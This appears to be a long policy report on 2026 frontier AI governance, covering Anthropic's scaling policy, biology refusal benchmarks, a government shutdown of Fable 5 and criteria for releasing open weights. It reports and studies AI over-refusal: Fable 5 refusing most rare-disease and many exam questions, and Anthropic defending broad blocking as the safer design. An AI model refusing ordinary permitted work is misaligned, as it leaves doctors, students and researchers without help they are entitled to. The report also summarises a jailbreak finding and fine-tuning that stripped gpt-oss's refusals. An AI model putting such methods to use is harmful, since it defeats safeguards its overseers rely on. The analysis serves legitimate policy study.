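Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and made the final judgement. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers examined the next version's rating and urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and arrange independent risk assessments. To their knowledge, the company had introduced no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026.

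### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Both thresholds belong to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic rewrote these rules in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Under version 3, Anthropic's specialists test a new model and write up their findings. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the model changes the overall risk. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models together. It must also publish a risk analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It did this for Mythos 5 in the system card.

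These are duties to examine and disclose. Under the old policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company dropped this promise and turned some safeguards, including a very high standard of computer security, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that stops alone falls behind. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

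The person who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was justified partly because some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The writer also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

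Anthropic still restricted Fable 5 heavily, but the critics have a good point that outsiders can no longer predict what would make it hold a model back. The practical difference from OpenAI may be smaller than it looks, though, since OpenAI's halting rule did not stop all work on Astra.

Later versions of the policy added some outside control. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the same main sections as version 3.0.

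### Refusals of diagnosis and exam questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) tested Fable 5 through the API on 6,845 questions from eight standard test sets. It also tested two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Test set | Content | Questions | Fable 5's refusal rate |
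|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of medical research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exam questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
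| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Medical scans | 429 | 0% |

Overall, Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, or 28%. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. Difficulty does not explain the gap. On MedQA, all three other models correctly answered 83% of the questions that Fable 5 missed, mostly by refusing. When Fable 5 answered a MedQA question, it was right 96.6% of the time.

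How much a user loses depends on the fallback. Opus 4.8 answered 95.0% of MedQA questions correctly by itself, so a medical student using Anthropic's app would have lost very little. A developer on the API who had not set up a fallback would have received no answer.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions. Both this figure and the study's 28% can be right, because Anthropic counted sessions on every subject, while the study counted single questions, all of them biomedical. A low average can also include frequent interruptions for one profession. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology, and the classifiers interrupted 30 of those and 10 sessions about security, they would interrupt 4% of all sessions but 75% of the biology sessions. The study's figure depends on its mix of test questions, so it is not a typical doctor's refusal rate.

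Okonkwo and colleagues could not identify the cause because they could only send questions and examine the replies. They considered two explanations: the biology classifier was blocking far more than its stated purpose required, or Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic had not disclosed. They were unsure partly because no refused question went to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the API does not pass requests on by default, so this was to be expected. Anthropic had also announced at launch that Fable 5 would hand over most requests about biology and chemistry. The classifier is therefore the more likely cause. The researchers do not report the category that the API gives for each refusal, and a repeat study that recorded these categories could probably identify the cause.

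It is still unclear why the classifier fired on some questions and not others. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the exam's first stage, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. On RareBench, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 questions it had refused before when the researchers removed the clinical role from the prompt.

Refusals seemed to depend on the type of disease. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases in a group made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8% in a group where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. These figures probably show which refusals persisted after the prompt was reworded, since they add up to the 1,011 refusals from the second run. The paper presents them as results from the original prompt, but that prompt left only seven questions unrefused in the whole test set.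 There were exceptions to the pattern, such as Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, where Fable 5 answered two cases and refused one. Some of the differences may be chance, because the researchers asked each question only once per prompt.

### How other companies' models treat routine and dangerous biology

Two other research groups tested whether models can distinguish routine biology from dangerous biology. Neither tested Fable 5, but their results show how much the companies differ.

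*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. In one routine task, the agent designs molecules that bind to a snake toxin, much as researchers do when developing antivenom. In one dangerous task, the user wants help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached data file shows that it is toxic.

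Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on dangerous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused both kinds of task most often. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than dangerous work. This is partly because the test filled the routine tasks with words like "pathogen" and left such words out of the dangerous ones, though a person with bad intentions would leave them out too.

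The systems that refused dangerous tasks more often also refused routine ones more often, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the stricter systems were mostly reacting to a wider range of words, not recognising more danger. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the agent examined the files. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Agents that examined the data sometimes found the hidden danger, but too few runs got that far to show how reliably.

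*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used direct questions instead. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three sets, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

| Set | Questions | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Nobody except specially vetted safety testers |
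| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky topics | Everyone |

They then tested 52 models from ten developers as an ordinary user would encounter them, so a model should have refused the first two sets and answered the third. The table shows results from the first round of tests.

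| Model | Refusals in the first two sets | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | About 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | About 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 5.6% | About 2% or less |

Anthropic's models missed the fewest dangerous questions and wrongly refused the most harmless ones. The two strictest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, made these wrongful refusals mostly on risky topics, so a student of virology would notice them more than a student of general biology.

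Better detection can reduce one error without increasing the other. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the first two sets and treated harmless questions almost the same as before. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen to 52.3%. A model's tier of safeguards can therefore change within weeks, without a new release to alert users.

Differences between companies also limit what one strict company can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions in the first two sets. But Marshall and colleagues did not grade the answers, and a weaker model may give bad advice, so strict safeguards on the most capable models may still be useful.

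Marshall and colleagues' proposal for verified scientists resembles the US rules for dangerous pathogens. Verified scientists would get answers to the dual-use questions, though developers could keep extra limits on questions about the pathogens and toxins on the government's list. Marshall and colleagues expect problems with shared or faked credentials and with institutions that have weak oversight. Intent is even harder to check than identity. A third of the questions they want closed to the public are in the dual-use set, so a company without such a programme has to either refuse many scientists or answer many people it hasn't verified.

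### Anthropic's reasons and later changes

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It gave two main reasons. First, a single case of misuse could be catastrophic, while a user whom the classifier wrongly flags still gets an answer from a weaker model. Second, building a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, during which nobody could have used Fable 5 for anything.

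Anthropic also argued that medical research is difficult to distinguish from weapons work. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A hostile government could disguise weapons work as this kind of research.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers against the rerouting of scientific questions, while Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery. Wintermute and colleagues argue more generally that refusals do real harm to legitimate research. Okonkwo and colleagues considered refusals the main limit on Fable 5's usefulness in medicine, since it did very well on the questions it answered.

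In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the trade-off. He argued that without the broad classifiers, people would have had Opus all the time, instead of in 5% of sessions, and no Fable 5. This is a strong argument for a quick general release, because even biologists were no worse off than before. It does less to justify making verified biologists wait, since Anthropic could have checked them individually while it improved the classifier for everyone else.

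The August update dealt with the most obvious mistakes. Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, with the biggest improvement expected for questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Anthropic reported that the new version still generally caught harmful requests but did not publish what share it missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update made the model less safe. The biomedical study predates this change, so its refusal rates probably overstate how often doctors and students have been refused since.

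Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Opus 5 needs its own safeguards because Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 ability too.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. It rated the new model above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2, and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. The cyber safeguards became less strict, and wrongful blocks fell by 60%, partly because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though still not to write attacks that use them.

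Anthropic has since introduced Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for security and life sciences, which only vetted organisations can use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced abilities on several models. For biologists, the company set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, an article on a consultancy's website, describes the programme as invitation-only. An invitation-only programme spares scientists a long application, but good researchers unknown to Anthropic cannot apply and have no decision to appeal.

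## The US government's review of frontier models before release in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tell the public at least roughly how they rate their models and vet their users. In June 2026 the US government also began to influence who could use the newest models, under rules it has mostly kept secret. Within a month it had invited developers to submit new models for review, caused Anthropic to shut down two models, and persuaded OpenAI to withhold one from the public.

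### The executive order and the shutdown of Fable 5

By May 2026 the White House had drafted an executive order on frontier models. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outside partners got it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Next Web reported that President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order could "dull America's edge". It also described the 90-day review as mandatory, but BGR does not list a mandatory review among the notable differences between the draft and the final version.

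Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which limit the technology that US companies can provide to foreigners, including those inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved users. Anthropic had launched both three days earlier.

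The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the campaign group Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit to obtain government records. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak in which a user asked Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. The company said this revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic wanted its products back, so its account is not neutral. But Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators wrote in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to the administration that the undisclosed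 concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

The restriction was also broader than the rule the Commerce Department cited as its legal basis, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The rule covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the department restricted foreigners from every country.

### How long Fable 5 was unavailable

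Published figures range from 18 days to three weeks, mainly because people stop counting at different events.

| Date | Event | Days since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models | 0 |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations get Mythos 5 back | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to customers | 19 |

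Nineteen days is the best figure for how long ordinary customers went without Fable 5. De Mooy (2026) gives this count in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, and it matches the date customers regained access, as reported in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which rounds the gap up to three weeks. The senators counted 18 days, up to the end of the controls. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the public had the model for only about three of its first 22 days.

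### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day some organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it helped officials design a repeatable process. It released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later.

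No public order required OpenAI to wait. But the company had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening, so it had good reason to think refusing would be risky. De Mooy suspects that AI companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

### What the order contains and what reporters have learnt

The order left the details to a "framework" that officials had to design within 60 days. They finished it on 1 August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Axios reports based on anonymous sources. Protect Democracy summarises those reports in its court filing. The table therefore keeps the order separate from the press reports.

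| | Text of the order | Press reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the review | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration, not a single office |
| What triggers it | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | A closed model with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security |
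| How long it lasts | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | 30 days |
| Conditions | Protections for security, confidentiality and intellectual property | A high-security environment, logged access and limits on access by the company's own staff |
| Possible decisions | Whether the model qualifies, and which partners get it early | No list of possible decisions reported |

The reported trigger is broader than the one in the order. A model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not meet a purely cyber threshold but could pose a risk to national security, and it is unclear whether it would qualify. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models.

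The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, which is easy to misread. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for a government access period of up to 30 days in their release schedules. Suppose a company wants to launch on 1 October and give partners the model two weeks earlier. If officials use all 30 days, the company has to give them the model by 18 August. If it allows only 30 days before the public launch and gives officials the model on 1 September, the launch slips to 15 October.

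The order gives reviewers no power to block a release. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and then launch against officials' advice. But the order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to the part that creates the review, and it doesn't remove the export control powers that the Commerce Department used in June. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. In practice, the review is voluntary for a developer that doesn't expect the government to use its other powers.

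### Whether the framework is still secret

The White House briefed selected companies on 4 August and planned to give details of the framework only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the tests of cyber capability but not the framework. One official acknowledged this but told Axios it did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

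Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have published it by early December.

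Nothing seems to have replaced the June order either. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord and the June order can coexist because the accord makes companies responsible for checking themselves, while the order gives the government access to their models.

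Federal agencies published guidance on 16 October on preparing for AI agents that exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the guidance's ten practices, such as restricting what an agent can access and building ways to stop it quickly. These practices could help a developer run tests safely, but they don't cover which models the government will want to review.

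### Developers who cannot predict the review

In the deterrence model, people compare the burden of a review with what they expect to gain from it. A company that missed the August briefing can't make that comparison, because it doesn't know whether its next model will qualify, how much work the review involves or what happens if officials dislike the results. Before the briefing, the news site Semafor reported that such companies could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

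A company that knows the rules may still doubt that taking part in the review will protect it. Anthropic says that the US government was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the government's directive came three days after launch. Officials may have learnt something new in between. But if an earlier test gives a developer no assurance, the main benefits of volunteering are good relations with officials and being able to advertise that a model was reviewed.

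Secrecy could also affect what companies build. A cautious developer might weaken a model's security skills to stay well below an unknown threshold, which would deprive defenders of a useful tool. Another might publish a model's weights, since the framework reportedly excludes open models. That would be the worst response for safety, because it can't be undone. Both possibilities are inferred from the incentives, and no developer has publicly given the framework as its reason for doing either.

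### Costs to customers and foreign users

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawsuits, has made the clearest documented complaint. It sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion's software developers work in Canada, and the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (Business Today, 2026).

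The word "existential" is hard to accept because Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days when it became unavailable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion called the model integral to building and running its platform. Legion could still use Anthropic's older models, so it lost only the difference between those and Fable 5. The controls ended a week after it sued. Even so, an engineering team that had just rebuilt its tools around a new model would have had to undo that work without notice.

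The episode also created work for companies that want to use future models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned clients that they might need controls on any internal tool or AI agent that sends data to a restricted model, because a foreign employee or contractor could be using the model indirectly. A large bank can probably build such controls, but a start-up with a few engineers abroad may find it easier to use a less capable model that is unlikely to be restricted.

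Foreign users had the least protection, because the directive covered all of them, whatever their work or the risk they posed. When the government first relaxed it, only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. A Canadian hospital that wanted to repair its own software was therefore treated the same as a hostile intelligence service. Nationality alone decided access, whereas many approval systems use it as one factor among several.

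The senators worry that customers will switch to Chinese models, which they see as cheaper and more predictable. They point out that shares in a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June shutdown. The rise shows at most that investors expected the company to benefit, not that customers switched, and other news could also have moved the price. The U.S. Senate letter also mentions that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during the July break-in, but it did so because US models refused to help with its investigation, not because of the government's review.

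### Why nobody can score the results

The order does not require the government to publish which models officials reviewed, what they found, how long they took or what the developers changed as a result. Without this information, outside evaluators cannot count the dangerous models that the review caught or missed, or the harmless ones that it delayed.

Even in the best-documented case, the June shutdown, the benefit is unknown. The shutdown may have prevented serious damage if officials had evidence that foreign attackers were about to use the jailbreak. But Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and if that is right, attackers could have used that model instead. Now that the controls have ended, the government could help resolve the question by publishing a summary of the evidence without the technical details.

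The small federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its reports, and officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio. The centre has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people think moving it closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, which is much harder to detect when the reports are private.

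### The arguments for secrecy and speed

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. But there are good reasons to keep part of it secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government cannot detect.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the tests, and even critics accept them. De Mooy wants officials to keep technical details classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review. She points to export rules on encryption, which for decades gave companies a public threshold for key length while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. Secrecy about the deadline or how to appeal is much harder to defend, because knowing that a test ends after 30 days doesn't help a developer cheat on it. Naming every trusted partner could attract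 thieves, but officials could publish the criteria for choosing them without the names.

The record gives some support to the argument for speed. Trump objected to the May draft on the grounds that a heavy process would slow American companies down, and the informal arrangement for GPT-5.6 kept the public waiting only 13 days. In an emergency, officials may also need to act before there is time for a hearing.

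But the June shutdown shows the harm that acting this fast can do. Because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans within 90 minutes, a directive aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer. Reversing the shutdown took 18 days of private negotiation. A better emergency rule would let officials act at once but require them to give written reasons within a few days and let the company respond to the evidence. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

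### Published thresholds and deadlines

A public threshold would let developers predict, before they pay for training, whether a model will be reviewed. The simplest threshold is the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set this at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Companies can measure this figure in advance, but De Mooy warns that it is a poor definition of danger. More efficient methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and a little further training can add dangerous skills without exceeding the threshold. She would use a published figure to decide which models need a closer look and rely on tests of dangerous abilities for the rest.

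Publishing a threshold for ability would tell companies the standard used to judge their models, but it wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber ability and still had to judge whether Astra met it.

De Mooy's proposal would set a deadline for the review, after which a model could go on sale unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Officials could approve the model, attach conditions, limit who gets it, delay it for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under that power. Automatic release could let a dangerous model through if testing ran late, but officials would still have their emergency powers and a strong reason to start testing early.

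A deadline doesn't help if nobody can spot the reviewer's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that, under the order, the NSA director both leads the decision on which models qualify and shares responsibility for designing the test. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, check the government's assessments. This would take extra time, but it would allow an independent check without publishing the tests.

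### Who benefits from the secrecy

In a September letter, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials showed the framework to selected companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

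The record supports only part of this charge. The only releases the government is known to have interrupted came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. Open-source developers have little to prepare for if the framework does exclude their models, and most small companies will never build a model near the threshold. But a smaller company building a powerful closed model is at a disadvantage because, unlike its rivals, it does not know what officials want. It would also find it harder to survive 19 days without its main product.

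Secrecy may widen gaps between customers more than between developers. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the undefined criteria for trusted partners could matter a great deal to companies that compete by adopting new models early. About 100 organisations had access in August, according to De Mooy. The order separately directs agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. But a rural hospital can't apply for early access without knowing the government's criteria.

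Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related objection during the GPT-5.6 preview. According to TechCentral, he thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". It is unclear from public accounts how far the government did this. OpenAI shared its partners' details with the authorities, who may have only read the list or may have gone as far as rejecting some partners. Under the order, developers and the government choose partners together.

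OpenAI also picks customers when it limits its most permissive security models to approved users, so it can hardly object to selection itself. But OpenAI publishes its entry conditions, and a security team it turns away can try Anthropic or Google. A team that the government leaves off its list might have to wait for every company's newest model. Governments know things about spies and criminals that companies don't, which is a good reason to let officials veto dangerous applicants but a much weaker reason to let them choose which harmless businesses get earlier access.

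## Criteria for releasing model weights

The White House framework reportedly leaves out open models, which are the hardest to control after release. Anthropic could shut down its hosted models in June, but no developer can withdraw a copy of the weights from someone else's computer. The developer also cannot see how people use that copy, so it may never find out that the release was a mistake.

Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public, because anyone can train the model further (fine-tuning). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta with less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 training examples. People also merge, shrink and republish altered models that the original developer has never tested. Reviewers therefore have to assess what the model could do without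 its safeguards before its weights are released.

### The Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, first published an early checklist for this decision, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in October 2023. Developers choose one of three types of model (specialised, advanced or frontier) and one of four types of release (open, hosted, closed or research), and a website produces a checklist for that combination. If a model fits two types, the developer should choose the more capable one.

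The checklist for a music generator with open weights is fairly short and includes testing for bias and publishing the model's main ingredients. The list for a hosted frontier model adds outside evaluators, incident reports and a plan for retiring the model. There is no checklist for a frontier model with open weights. The guidance instead advises developers to start with staged or restricted access and to consider open release only once they are confident they can manage the risks.

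Partnership on AI invited public comments until January 2024, according to its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023). Commenters pointed out that developers are not the only people responsible for an open model. The group then added recommendations for those who adapt models, host them or build products on them, as its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes. In November 2024 it published three fixed checklists, including one for advanced open models but still none for open frontier models. It then turned to AI agents.

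It is hard to tell whether the guidance reduced misuse. A 2026 follow-up covered 13 developers. Smith (2026), in *report on foundation model impacts released*, says that much more is now known about how people use AI models, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. Much of the information on use comes from companies that host their own models, so even less is known about open ones.

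### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the larger model. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. This second question is about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds, given what people can already do with existing tools.

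In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to find errors planted in laboratory protocols.

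On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. A reviewer who tested only the released model would have badly underestimated the danger. However, the fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the High threshold, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

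The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models to be harmful. But attackers will have years to find better methods, and OpenAI was testing its own product. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half before training, which seems to have had little effect on the model's ability in biology.

Marginal risk can also build up over many releases. If each new open model scored four points higher than the last on a 100-point test of dangerous biology, ten releases would raise the best score by 40 points. The gpt-oss comparison used models available at the time instead of the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework. The release test therefore needs the High threshold to limit how far the total risk can rise.

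### Classifying a model with MAIAM

Under MAIAM, a model's tier determines whether the developer may publish its weights. Tier 1, for learning, allows open weights. In Tier 2, for exploration, weights may be open or available only to registered users, depending on the model's capability. Tier 3, for frontier work, rules out public downloads.

A reviewer first rates the system on three axes, and the highest rating counts:

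- **Capability:** the amount of computing used in training sets a minimum, and standard benchmarks add detail. Tests of dangerous abilities matter most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy:** the scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
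- **Consequences:** a system for a field such as biological design or critical infrastructure gets a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose one.

The system's purpose then sets a minimum tier. A system for general education can be in Tier 1, one for research or development must be in Tier 2 or higher, and one for autonomous operation must be in Tier 3. A developer cannot lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

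Finally, demonstrated safety determines the access conditions within a tier. A system gets the broadest access its tier allows if it has passed the relevant tests and its safeguards still work after harmful fine-tuning. Otherwise, it gets the narrowest access or moves up a tier until the developer supplies the missing evidence.

The scheme's designers do not classify any named model, but OpenAI's tests provide enough information to try it on gpt-oss-120b.

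| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Substantial, but below High even after harmful fine-tuning | Tier 2 |
| Autonomy | Can browse the web and use tools, with or without supervision | Tier 2 or 3, depending on the software around it |
| Consequences | General-purpose | No increase |
| Purpose | For developers to use and adapt | At least Tier 2 |
| Safety | Fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals | Narrowest access in Tier 2, or Tier 3 for now |

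OpenAI let anyone download the model under a permissive licence. MAIAM would probably have required users to register and might have ruled out publication altogether.

The safety step would produce the same result for almost any open model, because removing safeguards is so cheap. Applied strictly, it could even move a small teaching model out of Tier 1, where weights are meant to be freely available. A better condition would require the model to remain acceptably safe after someone removes its safeguards, which is what OpenAI tested. The autonomy rating has a similar weakness, since whoever holds the weights decides how much autonomy to give the model. For open weights, reviewers should probably rate the most autonomous use the model can support.

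### A model of whom withholding delays

MAIAM narrows access as risk rises, which makes sense if the restrictions mainly stop attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that the restrictions may delay defenders more than attackers. A spy agency or wealthy criminal group may be able to get around them by stealing the weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers or using a foreign model, which a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often can't do.

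Commey compares four policies:

- hosted access only
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

The welfare that each policy produces is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit from things such as privacy and competition, H is the yearly harm, and I is a one-time loss, mainly from being unable to recall published weights. The integral sums over all future years, and the discount rate ρ makes later years count less.

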